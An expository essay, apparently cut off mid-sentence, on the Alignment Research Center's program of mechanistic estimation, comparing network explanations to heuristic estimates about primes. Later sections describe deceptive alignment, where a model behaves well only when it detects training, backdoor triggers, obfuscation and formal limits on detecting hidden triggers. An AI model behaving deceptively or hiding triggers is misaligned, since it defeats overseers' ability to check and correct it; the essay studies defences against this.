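ARC's difficulty with approximation errors also appears in research that aims for proofs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. Checking every possible list proves such a bound reliably but slowly. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs that use knowledge of how the network works, and found that a more faithful understanding led to tighter bounds.

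The main obstacle was "compounding structureless errors." After the analyst describes the main pattern in a table of weights, small differences with no visible pattern remain. A proof must allow for all of these differences pushing the result in the worst direction, and these allowances accumulate from one step to the next.

If the neuron's 10,000 terms are leftovers of size 0.01, they could add up to 100, so a proof that uses only their sizes must allow for 100. If we presume that their signs are independent, we expect a sum of size about 1. A heuristic estimate could therefore be far tighter than a bound proved from the same understanding of the network.

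However, the presumption is reasonable only if the leftovers are unrelated to the values they multiply. If 51% of their signs agree with a signal, the sum is around 2 and will not average out across neurons that share the bias. "Structureless" may just mean that the analyst hasn't found any structure yet. The primes had the same problem, as Maier's theorem showed that a remainder that looked random still contained the effect of small primes.

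### A short list of frequencies

The trained network most like the primes is one that learned modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder on division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, and it eventually answered almost all the others correctly too. A default estimate of its accuracy would be 1 in 113.

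The network represents each number as a position on several circles. For a frequency k, it turns a into the cosine and sine of 2πka/113. The next steps combine the values for a and b, using the identity

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

and a similar one for sines. The network then gives each possible answer c a score that is approximately a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over its frequencies. Each cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer and is less than 1 otherwise.

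With a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the runner-up 0.998. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores above 2.6. A wrong answer can score high at one or two frequencies but not at all five, so small errors in the weights rarely change the result.

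These five numbers act much like the small primes in the twin prime estimate. Each has a known formula, and their effects combine simply, by addition here and by multiplication for the primes. When Nanda and colleagues removed the other frequencies from the network's output, its performance improved slightly, so the rest does behave like noise. There are 56 possible frequencies and about 3.8 million ways to choose five of them, so specifying the list takes only about 22 bits.

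We know the small primes in advance, but we have to inspect each network to find its frequencies, because training from different random starting weights produces different ones. Knowing the frequencies doesn't give us the exact accuracy, which depends on how well the network's neurons carry out the multiplication. For a variant of the network, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle. They used this to bound the error without checking every input.

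### Which trained networks need few corrections

The number of weights in a network does not reliably predict how many corrections it needs. The modular addition network has more than 200,000 weights, and a five-item list explains most of its behaviour. The AlgZoo network has 432 and still lacks an adequate explanation. The task seems to matter more. Addition on a circle has an exact symmetry that frequencies describe naturally. Finding the second-largest number also has a simple solution, but the version ARC built uses 22 neurons. The AlgZoo network has only 16, and apparently uses a mixture of approximations instead.

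For a network with a trained second layer, the number of coefficients needed to correct the default estimate depends on what the network has learned. One coefficient is enough if it has learned the product of four inputs, but an arbitrary function of 100 inputs may need millions, even though training changed the same set of weights in both cases.

Language models look much less like the primes. Even in Wu and Hilton's small transformers, removing every covariance left large errors, whose size varied with the type of input. A model trained on ordinary text also has to learn many separate facts about words and their uses, and no single symmetry generates them all. The spectra of large networks are consistent with this, since they have a long tail of unusual directions, whereas the modular addition network has five frequencies. Some large language models might still have a compact description,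 but none of these experiments gives a reason to expect one.

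## Whether every failure of a default estimate has an explanation of usable length

If language models need far more corrections than the primes do, the strong reading of the comparison fails for them. The weak reading could still hold, since it requires only that every badly wrong default estimate has a structural reason that someone could write down in a form an estimator can use. Fermat's equation for cubes fits this pattern, because a single identity explains why the default fails. It is much less clear that every such failure has a reason, or that the reason is short enough to use.

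### Coincidences and their reasons

Mathematical experience has led to the belief that a mathematical coincidence always has a reason if it seems too extreme to be luck. Gowers (2023) calls this the no-coincidence principle in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*

One of his examples is (1 + √2)³⁰, which is so close to a whole number that its decimal part begins with eleven 9s. We would expect this less than once in a hundred billion tries for an arbitrary number built from square roots. It happens because (1 + √2)³⁰ + (1 − √2)³⁰ is a whole number, since the terms containing √2 cancel when we expand the powers. As (1 − √2)³⁰ is only about 3 × 10⁻¹², (1 + √2)³⁰ must fall just short of a whole number.

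Gowers uses the principle to explain why mathematicians can be confident in statements they haven't proved. For example, they are confident that each digit of pi occurs a tenth of the time in the long run, though nobody can prove even that the digits don't all become 0s and 1s from some point on. In his view, a lasting bias would need a reason, and almost any reason he can imagine would have produced a visible bias within the first million digits. He takes "probably true" to mean that there is unlikely to be a reason for the opposite. He also suggests that, on average, greater coincidences are easier to explain.

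Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, distinguishes the no-coincidence principle from ordinary induction. If 11% of the first million digits of pi were 3s, the excess would be 33 standard deviations. Induction would lead us to expect the excess to continue, but the no-coincidence principle would imply only that it has a reason, which might not apply to later digits. In the √2 example, the reason for the eleven 9s also explains why the next digit is a 6.

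The principle can't apply to every statement. For example, 2¹²⁰⁰ has a particular string of twenty digits starting at the 201st. The default estimate gave that string a probability of one in 10²⁰, and only the calculation explains why it appears. Gowers therefore limits the principle to natural statements, roughly those without arbitrary constants. A statement that lists the twenty digits contains twenty arbitrary constants, which account for all of its improbability.

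### A version for circuits

"Reason" and "natural" are informal terms, so people who disagree about the principle have no way to settle it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* replaces the principle with a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit C has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

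To make a default estimate, we treat C as a random rearrangement of all the strings of 3n bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. We therefore expect about 2ⁿ such cases, and the chance of having none is roughly e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 20, we expect about one million cases, and the chance that C has property P is about e^(−1,000,000).

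We can compare this with the number of circuits. ARC suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates, each gate acting on three bits. For n = 20, a circuit has 8,000 gates, and there are fewer than e^170,000 possible circuits. We would not expect even one of them to have property P from the default estimate alone. But some do. A circuit that flips every bit, for example, has property P for the obvious reason that it turns the final zeros into ones.

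ARC's conjecture is that there is a verification algorithm V, which receives a circuit C and a string of advice π and runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size), such that:

- for every C with property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

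A single V has to work for all circuits, but each circuit can have its own advice. The conjecture requires only that good advice exists, so finding it may be very hard.

Because the second condition requires only 99%, the advice can fall short of a proof. According to ARC, requiring 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. From any ordinary circuit D, we can build a reversible circuit that copies an input x and flips its own last n bits unless D(x) = 1. This circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. A verifier that made no mistakes would therefore give short, checkable proofs that circuits never output 1, and such proofs probably don't always exist.

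The 99% requirement allows V some mistakes, and ARC gives an example in which V has to make them. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Among inputs ending in n zeros, the scrambled part can then take only 2ⁿ values, so we expect one bad case instead of 2ⁿ, and the chance of none is about 37%. V must accept the circuits of this kind that have property P. They have no other structure for π to describe, so a π showing that n bits are untouched must be enough. V will then also accept the other 63%, which lack P. Here π makes property P plausible without proving it, as a heuristic argument would.

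*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. This is a reason not to attach much importance to the exact percentage.

ARC chose reversible circuits after simpler versions failed. The first version was about ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. A verifier could handle those without advice by trying a few random inputs. Also, many random ordinary circuits give the same output for every input, so this behaviour isn't surprising. For a random reversible circuit, finding an input that violates property P takes about 2ⁿ tries, which is infeasible for n = 100.

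### Evidence for and against the conjecture

Nobody has proved the conjecture or found a suitable V. ARC thinks that advice only slightly longer than the circuit would probably be enough. It also suspects that the conjecture, if true, doesn't follow from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out a circuit that has property P by luck. ARC's confidence in the conjecture comes from the same experience as Gowers's principle, but many theoretical computer scientists expect it to be false. One reason to doubt it is that some facts may have no explanation shorter than the computation that establishes them.

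A similar principle can be proved for triangles in random graphs. Take three groups of n points and link each pair of points from different groups with probability 1/√n. The expected number of triangles is n^1.5, or one million for n = 10,000. By the default estimate, we would not expect even one of all the possible graphs to have many more than n^1.75 triangles (ten million in this case). A fast verifier can recognise every such graph, given advice no longer than a constant times the length of the list of links. Counting triangles is much simpler than tracing what a circuit does, but the example shows that the idea is coherent.

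David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, points to a possible counterexample. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their columns. According to the Hadamard conjecture, there is one for every size that is a multiple of 4. In a 16 × 16 table, two random rows agree in exactly half of their columns with probability 0.196, and there are 120 pairs of rows. If we treat the pairs as independent, we should expect about 2 × 10⁻⁸ Hadamard matrices of this size, but there are in fact a great many.

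For sizes that are powers of 2, the reason is a simple construction that doubles a smaller table. But no known construction covers every multiple of 4, and Matolcsi reports that he and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for the general case. ARC is therefore more or less committed to the view that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation nobody has found. Matolcsi calls this an awkward belief to build a research agenda on. A better default than independent pairs might remove the surprise, but someone would have to specify and justify that default.

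### Matching random sampling

The conjecture about circuits concerns a yes-or-no property. For networks, ARC wants numerical estimates, and the matching sampling principle is its standard for how good they should be. The network M has weights θ and takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x. For each c, the quantity to estimate is the average of M(c, x) over x. For example, c could be a chess position and x the random choices made while playing out the game.

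The Alignment Research Center states the principle as follows. For every architecture M, there is an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π with |π| ≤ O(|θ|), meaning that π is at most a constant times as long as θ. With this π, G meets three conditions for every tolerance ε > 0:

1. It runs in time O(Time(M)/ε²), which is about the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² random inputs.
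2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most the error expected from that many samples: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].
3. It is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for example, G can take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network. If the network answers yes about half the time in every context, G's typical error must be at most half a percentage point.

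Ordinary sampling already meets the first two conditions, even with an empty explanation. The principle is therefore interesting only because of the third condition, that the estimator be "mechanistic", and ARC has no formal definition of that term. ARC's researchers say their judgments about it are firm enough to guide their work, but others could disagree about whether a proposed estimator qualifies.

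Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with the Liouville function λ, which is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. Suppose we want its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰, and the values for 1,000 of them add up to −40. Sampling gives an estimate of −40/1,000 = −0.04. A mechanistic estimator that treats the values as independent coin tosses assigns every unchecked number an expected value of zero, so it returns −40/2³⁰, or about −0.00000004. If the values of λ turned out not to be independent, this estimate could be terrible until someone supplied the reason for the dependence as advice.

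### What goes into an explanation

A small example illustrates why the Alignment Research Center expects such an estimator to keep up with sampling. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits and its average output is 49%, but the default estimate is 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference, but a mechanistic estimator has to detect it without sampling.

If the difference arises because several gates share inputs, π can list the shared inputs, and G can correct the default without running the circuit. But the output might instead depend only on the first ten bits, and 49% of their 1,024 settings might happen to give a 1. That is well within chance, since the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points. Then π should contain only the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and G checks the 1,024 settings itself.

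If G has time to check only 512 settings, it counts the rest as half ones and half zeros. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. This improvement is modest, which is why ARC promises only to match sampling in general. ARC expects to do much better than sampling on trained networks because they contain more structure.

In this example, the explanation π contains the structure, and the estimator G calculates the accidents. For the primes, π would contain the corrections for small primes, and G would calculate the small fluctuations of the actual counts around the corrected estimate.

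### An explanation as large as the network

The whole correction for twin primes fits on one line because a short formula gives the factor for every prime. For a network with a trillion weights, Christiano hopes for an explanation roughly a trillion numbers long.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has two reasons for thinking that an explanation need not be larger than the network. The first is practical: ARC hopes to learn π during training, which is feasible only if updating π takes about as much compute as updating θ. The second is that an object with much more independent structure than its own size would be an outrageous coincidence. For example, a network described by a million bits is one of 2^1,000,000 possibilities. If we list a million independent properties that each hold for half of these networks, we expect only one network to have them all, so we should not expect to find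 a network with two million such properties.

Random contexts keep a π of this size from being a store of answers instead of an explanation. ARC's first version of the principle had no context c, so π could simply state the average output, and G would copy it. If c has 40 bits, there are about 1.1 trillion possible contexts, so a list of answers would be longer than the list of weights in a trillion-weight network. Each further bit doubles the list. To do well on average over random contexts, π has to contain something the answers have in common.

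The questions have to be random because π is fixed before c is chosen. Someone who could choose c freely might encode a difficult program in it, and π would contain nothing about that program. Christiano allows for this by adding that if someone picks a specific question that takes n bits to state, G may need another n bits of advice.

Repeating the weights in π would also be useless, since G already has them. With unlimited time, G could in principle compute every answer from the weights by running the network on every possible input, so π can only save time. Similarly, we could count the twin primes below any limit directly, and the Hardy–Littlewood formula only makes the count unnecessary. An "explanation" in ARC's sense is therefore something like stored work that helps with many questions, and it doesn't require anyone to understand why the network behaves as it does.

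The two algorithms also differ in whether they must check their advice. In the circuit conjecture, V has to reject almost all random circuits whatever advice comes with them, so it must check the advice against the circuit to some extent. In the matching sampling principle, G may use π without checking it. ARC considers a version in which G has to check π, but that version would allow G to run longer by a factor of |θ|, which is a trillion for a network with a trillion weights.

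The principle covers much more than neural networks. M could be a universal computer that stops after a million steps, with θ as its program, and ARC notes that an estimator for this case would give estimators for every other architecture. In a related case, G gets no explanation, and the program is the random context. As ε shrinks, G must still approach the right answer for every program, including those with elaborate structure, so it would probably have to search for structure itself. ARC calls this claim "arguably bold".

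### Vaintrob's objection

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC, came away thinking the whole project rested on a confusion. The primes often behave as if they were independent once we allow for an obvious common cause, and so do randomly chosen variables in a large statistical model. To Vaintrob, this meant only that simple distributions turn up in both places. Cats' coat colours also follow predictable probabilities, but that doesn't imply a joint theory of statistics and cats. ARC wanted one formal language for both proofs and statistical estimates, and he saw no reason to think one existed.

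He changed his mind after talking with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He was convinced by the no-coincidence principle for circuits, where logical and statistical reasons have to work together.

Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits and five output bits never outputs 00000. For a random function, the chance of this is (31/32)^(2¹⁰⁰), which is practically zero. Now suppose the last output bit depends on only three of the input bits. These have eight possible settings, so the last bit is always 1 with probability 1/2⁸, or one in 256, and if it is always 1, the circuit can't output 00000. Given this structure, the statistical argument makes the missing output a fairly mild coincidence.

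But the reason could also be logical. The last bit might be 1 unless part of the circuit finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis within some range. Explaining the output then requires knowing that the hypothesis holds in that range. A single circuit can contain both kinds of structure, so a general language for explaining surprising circuits would need to combine proofs with statistical estimates. Vaintrob now considers this an interesting and well-motivated problem.

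He still thinks that any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle is almost certainly false or unprovable. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof in a given system of axioms, so some logical reasons will stay out of reach. Cryptography also makes it possible to build a circuit whose surprising behaviour has a reason nobody can find without a secret key. He would rather ARC studied particular kinds of system than general questions about logic. He also did not think its results at the time were enough to show that the field was productive.

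The incompleteness objection is weaker against ARC's conjecture than against a theory of proofs, because V can accept a circuit based on a good heuristic argument rather than a proof. The cryptographic objection is more serious, because a short reason may exist, as the conjecture requires, but be too hard to find in practice.

Vaintrob also calls the twin prime example largely a "red herring". This seems right about the theory ARC wants to build. The twin prime estimate combines a default with elementary facts about remainders and does not use the difficult theorems about gaps between primes, so it gives little idea of how lengthy proofs and statistical estimates would fit together in one explanation. Number theory does provide a record of surprises that turned out to have reasons, usually short enough for people to find and write down.

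### Facts that a network learns from data

That record has another limitation. Every fact about the primes follows from the definition of a prime, whereas a language model also reflects the world that its training text describes. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name became president and people wrote about him. The network absorbed this empirical regularity from its data, and no analysis of the network alone could show why the two words belong together.

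Matolcsi argued in 2025 that ARC's plans were most likely to fail because of these facts. An explanation has to take some of them as given. But if it can take any observed regularity as given, it can include "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as one more fact about the training data, and then it wouldn't show whether the model is honest or only pretending. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which regularities an explanation may take as given.

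Demanding the deepest possible explanation of everything would not help. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two facts. An explanation that derived both from gravity would be better by ordinary standards, but an algorithm looking for such explanations might spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned. The search could take far longer than training did and never reach the facts that matter for safety.

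Matolcsi also asked how an explanation could cover a model's use of outside tools. If a model solves problems by running code or searching the internet, its weights only partly explain its success. ARC answered that an explanation should contain as much information about these tools as the model does, but Matolcsi never understood how to turn that into a definition. He put the chance of ARC's full plan succeeding at about 0%, while his colleagues usually put it at 10–20%.

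The small networks in AlgZoo avoid the problem because their inputs and the right answers both have exact mathematical definitions. Hilton at first defended a limited goal of this kind, which was to develop a formal theory of explanations far enough to apply it convincingly to neural networks. After further discussion, he conceded that Matolcsi was basically right. Any model realistic enough to raise alignment concerns will have learned from real data, so no realistic application can avoid empirical regularities. He still expected the problem to become more concrete, and therefore easier, once researchers had a working notion of explanation for purely mathematical cases.

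Unexplained facts about real data remain even if real inputs are replaced with the output of a generative network that turns random numbers into realistic text or images. The replacement makes every question about the model purely mathematical, but the generative network learned from real data, so its weights contain the same facts.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied in 2026, after returning to ARC, that its position had changed. In 2025, ARC had expected to treat some logical facts as brute regularities too, such as the rule that a chess queen is worth nine pawns. He agrees that this was worrying. A queen's value follows from the rules and from how the players play. If an explanation could leave that unexplained, it was hard to see why it couldn't also leave a model's honesty unexplained.

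ARC now aims to explain everything about a system that is purely computational. If a model plays chess against a known opponent, ARC wants to derive how much less likely the model is to win after losing its queen, and to do so more accurately than by playing out games. ARC would learn from examples only facts about an unknown distribution of inputs. This is more ambitious than the earlier plan but easier to test, because ARC can't excuse a failed explanation by calling the system's behaviour an empirical regularity.

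Christiano proposes a preference for simple facts about the data, rather than a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of a network's weights. The statement "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model, because spelling it out requires describing the model. An explanation should therefore consist of a very large number of simple facts about the data, from which the estimator derives the network's behaviour mechanistically. If the data pair each x with the value of a completely random function, they have no simpler description, and the explanation has to include the pairs themselves.

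Christiano also thinks that ARC no longer has to decide which features of a network deserve an explanation. The explanation should cover all of the network's learned structure, and the estimator can work out unstructured details when a question requires them. ARC still has to choose which facts to learn about the outside world. He wants to model roughly the same facts that the network models, by learning whatever is needed to predict the network's loss. The explanation could then include falling apples and the orbiting Moon as separate facts without including gravity.

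This gives a clearer answer than ARC had in 2025, but nobody has tried it on a trained network. Christiano says ARC has given the question less attention than the others and that some conceptual problems remain. He expects to be able to test the idea quickly once ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings, which it can't do yet. Matolcsi said he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond.

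Winer, of the Alignment Research Center, gives another reason for treating the data and the model differently. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help instead of relationship advice, so someone has to measure it. He considers measuring it safe because gradient descent has heavily optimised the model's weights to look good to us, while nothing has optimised the world that way.

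Learning about the data's distribution first can also give a more accurate estimate from the same samples. Suppose inputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean, and we want to know how often an input exceeds 3. If the true mean is 0, 0.135% of inputs do. Counting them among T samples gives a squared error of about 0.00135/T. If we instead use the samples to estimate the mean and then calculate the answer from the bell curve, the squared error is about 0.00002/T, almost 70 times smaller. But the accuracy of this calculation depends on the bell curve assumption, and no one can write down the distribution of real text so simply.

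### Finding structure and putting it to use

Even in a purely computational system, someone has to find the structure and express it in a form that the estimator can use. We can easily show that some short description exists. If a surprising property holds for only one in 2ᵏ of all possible settings of the weights, we can number the settings that have the property and identify ours by its number. This takes about k fewer bits than writing out the weights. But recovering the weights from that number could require going through every possible setting, so the description is useless to the estimator.

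A random string has no description much shorter than itself, yet the word "random" covers everything important about it. Winer therefore turns to a measure called sophistication, which counts only the bits needed to describe a set in which the object looks typical. Granville's model does something similar for the primes. It excludes the multiples of small primes, and the actual primes then look much like a typical random set. An explanation of this kind would let ARC treat a trained network as a typical draw from some more complicated distribution, and then use methods designed for random networks.

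Winer illustrates the difficulty with AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed can specify all its weights, but running that program means repeating all of the training. He suggests that the right advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

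ARC has also considered splitting the problem in two. It would first find an estimator that works without advice for every program that can't be efficiently compressed. For any program that can be, the compressed version would serve as the explanation. This plan depends on the hope that any structure that could mislead the estimator also makes a program easier to compress. ARC does not know whether an algorithm could find the compressed version in about the time that training takes.

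Winer calls many of these ideas "half-baked" and admits that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type, a limitation that applies to all of the ideas. ARC's successes with random networks needed no explanation π, and its work on trained second layers is incomplete. ARC has a general account of what an explanation of a trained network should do but no complete example of one, whereas people studying the primes had found corrections and had a working method long before anyone tried to say in general what a correction was.

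## Structure selected to mislead the estimator

People who looked for corrections to estimates about primes had another advantage, because nobody chose the primes and their structure is unrelated to any attempt to estimate them. An optimiser selects a trained network's weights, and it may have favoured weights that make an estimate go wrong. For this reason Winer, of the Alignment Research Center, is willing to rely on measurements of the outside world but not of the model, whose weights gradient descent has optimised "quite possibly to fool us". The one danger he allows for in the outside world is data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading material in the training data.

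### An average that nobody arranged

Winer's estimate of the average of the Liouville function λ up to 2³⁰ involves no adversary. It assumes that λ is +1 about half the time and −1 the other half, which number theorists have proved in the limit of large numbers. It also assumes that the values of λ at different numbers are uncorrelated. Nobody has proved this, but Winer writes that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis would be enough for this estimate, because it is equivalent to the total of λ up to N growing hardly faster than √N. Nobody knows whether it would also rule out every correlation between neighbouring values.

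If the values behave like coin tosses, their total over 2³⁰ numbers is typically about 2¹⁵, or 33,000, so their average is about 0.00003. The default estimate of zero is then about a thousand times more accurate than the average of 1,000 random values, whose typical error is 0.03. The default could still fail if λ has a regularity that nobody has noticed. But no process has searched many versions of λ for one with a large regularity.

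### How much selection a default estimate survives

Suppose a random candidate has a property with probability p by default, and someone draws 2ᵏ candidates to look for one that has it. On average, 2ᵏp of them do, so the chance that at least one does is at most 2ᵏp, whether or not the candidates are independent. Choosing one of 2ᵏ candidates is k bits of selection. A default estimate that rules out the property therefore remains reliable after k bits of selection only when 2ᵏp is small.

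By default, SHA-256 turns a given input into 256 zeros with probability p = 2⁻²⁵⁶, and k bits of selection can raise that probability to at most 2ᵏp. Trying about a million inputs applies 20 bits of selection, so the chance of finding one that works is at most 2⁻²³⁶, or about one in 10⁷¹. If some property of a network's weights has the same default probability and an optimiser applies a million bits of selection, the bound is 2^999,744. A bound of 1 or more doesn't rule anything out, and this one reaches 1 at k = 256.

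Selection can produce a surprising result even when the estimate for each candidate is right. Someone who tries a million inputs to SHA-256 and keeps the output with the most leading zero bits will typically get one with about 20. That output looks like a one-in-a-million event by itself, but the search explains it, not anything inside SHA-256.

Number theory involves some selection too, since mathematicians choose which questions to ask about the primes. But a mathematician who looked at a million patterns would apply only about 20 bits of selection. If a pattern with a default probability of 10⁻³⁰ occurred, the number of patterns she had tried could not explain it, and she would be right to look for a structural reason.

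A similar limit applies to trained networks, even though gradient descent doesn't draw candidates at random. Suppose one in 2ᵏ of all settings of the weights has a loss as low as the trained network's, and we treat the trained network as a random pick from those settings. If a share p of all settings has some property, then at most a share 2ᵏp of the low-loss settings can have it, so the trained network has it with probability at most 2ᵏp. The share gets that high only if every setting with the property also has low loss. This limit is weak for large networks, because k can be as large as the number of bits in the weights.

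Far less selection can ruin a default estimate. If 1,000 neurons each have 10,000 random signs, the chance that 51% of all the signs agree with a shared signal is about 2^−2,900. Training can therefore produce this bias with only about 2,900 bits of selection, or 0.03% of the ten million bits in the signs.

### Selecting for an unusual average

It takes much more selection to move an average. If the averages of random functions follow a bell curve, the highest of 2ᵏ lies about √(2k ln 2) standard deviations above their mean. The highest of 2¹⁰⁰, far more than anyone could test, is only about 12 standard deviations above it. For a random function that gives 0 or 1 on each of 2³⁰ inputs, one standard deviation is about 0.0015 percentage points, so this much selection raises the average from 50% to 50.018%. Raising it to 51% would take about 310,000 bits of selection. Nobody could select that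 strongly by testing candidates one at a time, but a network described by a million bits is large enough to allow it.

The Alignment Research Center uses functions like this to decide whether an estimator should have to check its explanation π. Suppose a training algorithm tries 2¹⁰⁰ random settings of the weights and keeps the one that gives the function with the highest average. Someone who watched the search can state this in π. The estimator can then add 12 standard deviations to 50% and get almost exactly the right average without running the function. But it has to accept π without checking it, because the finished function looks like any other random function apart from its average.

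An estimator that accepted only checkable claims could learn that the function is random, but not that someone had selected it. It would start from an estimate of 50%, and its squared error would be about 1.4k/N times the variance of a single output, where N is the number of inputs. Sampling with m runs has a squared error of 1/m times that variance, so it is more accurate once m exceeds N/(1.4k). For k = 100 and N = 2³⁰, that is about 7.7 million runs. If the estimator could run for 100 times as long as those runs take, it could check about 770 million of the 1.07 billion inputs directly and would again be more accurate than sampling.

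The selection can use up to about |θ| bits, so an estimator that checks its explanation may need to run about |θ| times as long. ARC would therefore allow it this extra time, but doubts that it would be feasible in practice.

### Low loss, accidental hiding and obfuscation

A default estimate can fail on a trained network even if training did not select for that failure. Ordinary training builds dependencies because they lower the loss. The five frequencies in the modular addition network make the default estimate of its accuracy badly wrong, but training had no tendency to hide them, and researchers found them. Such a network is like the primes, whose structure was not selected to mislead an estimator either.

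In the plan that Winer describes, the Alignment Research Center would estimate how often a model causes a catastrophe, make that estimate part of the loss, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Gradient descent would favour any weights with a low estimate, including weights for which the estimate is wrong, so the plan needs an estimator that stays accurate during this training. When Wu and colleagues trained a small student network on an estimate of its own error, the student still learned despite the flaws in the estimate. However, its layers were only eight units wide, so the result is weak evidence about large networks.

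Structure can also be hidden by accident. For example, if 50.5% of a table's signs agree with a signal, the singular values don't reveal the signal. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* makes the more general point that most trained networks remain largely unreadable to the researchers who study them.

The post is mainly about deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model recognises that it is in training, behaves well for that reason, and behaves differently when it sees no signs of training. On the training inputs, such a model has about the same loss as a reliably cooperative one, so the loss does little to steer gradient descent towards one over the other. Training could produce a deceptive model without anyone intending it.

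Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it gives the same outputs but its code reveals nothing else about how it works. Winer reports that most cryptographers believe this is possible for any program, including a neural network. This suggests that some structure cannot be found efficiently from finished weights.

### Formal limits on finding a hidden trigger

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger, and almost normally everywhere else. An earlier result by Goldwasser and colleagues implies that, in the worst case, nobody can feasibly tell from a model's weights whether it has one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore give the defender a specific input to judge as well. They study the following game:

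1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, whose outputs are 0 or 1, from a known class of functions.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

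The attacker can't be allowed to choose the trigger. Otherwise he could take any two functions that agree on most inputs, call either one the original, and use an input where they differ as the trigger. The defender could then do no better than guess.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)), where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and ε is the fraction of inputs the attacker may change. The VC dimension of the class, d, is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For neural networks, d is roughly the number of weights. If d is a million and the attacker may change one input in a billion, the defender's chance of error is on the order of 0.1%. If the attacker may change one input in a million, the defender may do no better than guessing.

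The defender can win by training new functions on small samples of the given function's outputs. A small sample will probably miss the altered inputs, so the new functions approximate the original. The defender then runs the new functions on the suspicious input and flags it if most of their outputs differ from the given function's.

For deceptive alignment, ARC thinks it is reasonable to assume that dε is small, since training would otherwise expose the bad behaviour and remove it. But ARC doubts that the strategy would carry over. A deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is in training, so the trigger is not random. A new model trained from scratch could also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first.

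The results are worse for a defender limited to realistic computing time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that for circuits of moderate size, an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing, even when the two functions differ on a single input. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the functions in their proof, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense.

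These results are about recognising one bad input. Changing a function on one input hardly moves its average, so an estimate of the average could remain excellent. The results threaten estimates of rare failures and any method that has to decide whether a particular input is safe.

Simpler functions can be much easier to defend. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input and gives the answer at the leaf it reaches. If a tree has 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input reaches a leaf 30 or more questions deep is less than one in a million. A defender can therefore flag any input that ends at such a leaf, which takes about as long as running the tree once. This defence uses how the tree reached its answer and needs no other inputs.

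A similar check on Boolean formulas would look for gates that receive an unlikely combination of inputs. But Thomas Read found a formula with a hidden trigger in which every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight on random inputs, so no combination looks unlikely. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form makes the rare event obvious. An estimator may therefore miss structure because of how a function is written, even if the function is simple.

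### Building the explanation during training

ARC's reply is to use the training process as well as the finished weights. Winer describes a plan to watch training and record new structure as it enters the weights, so that the explanation π gains whatever information the model learns. For example, if the model learned which moves to favour in a certain kind of Go position, π would gain that rule of thumb. If a harmful plan depended on a scientific fact that the model had learned but people didn't know, the estimate of catastrophe would reflect that fact.

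The Alignment Research Center calls its formal version of this idea "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights T(s). The seed contains all the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The claim is that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation E(s), such that:

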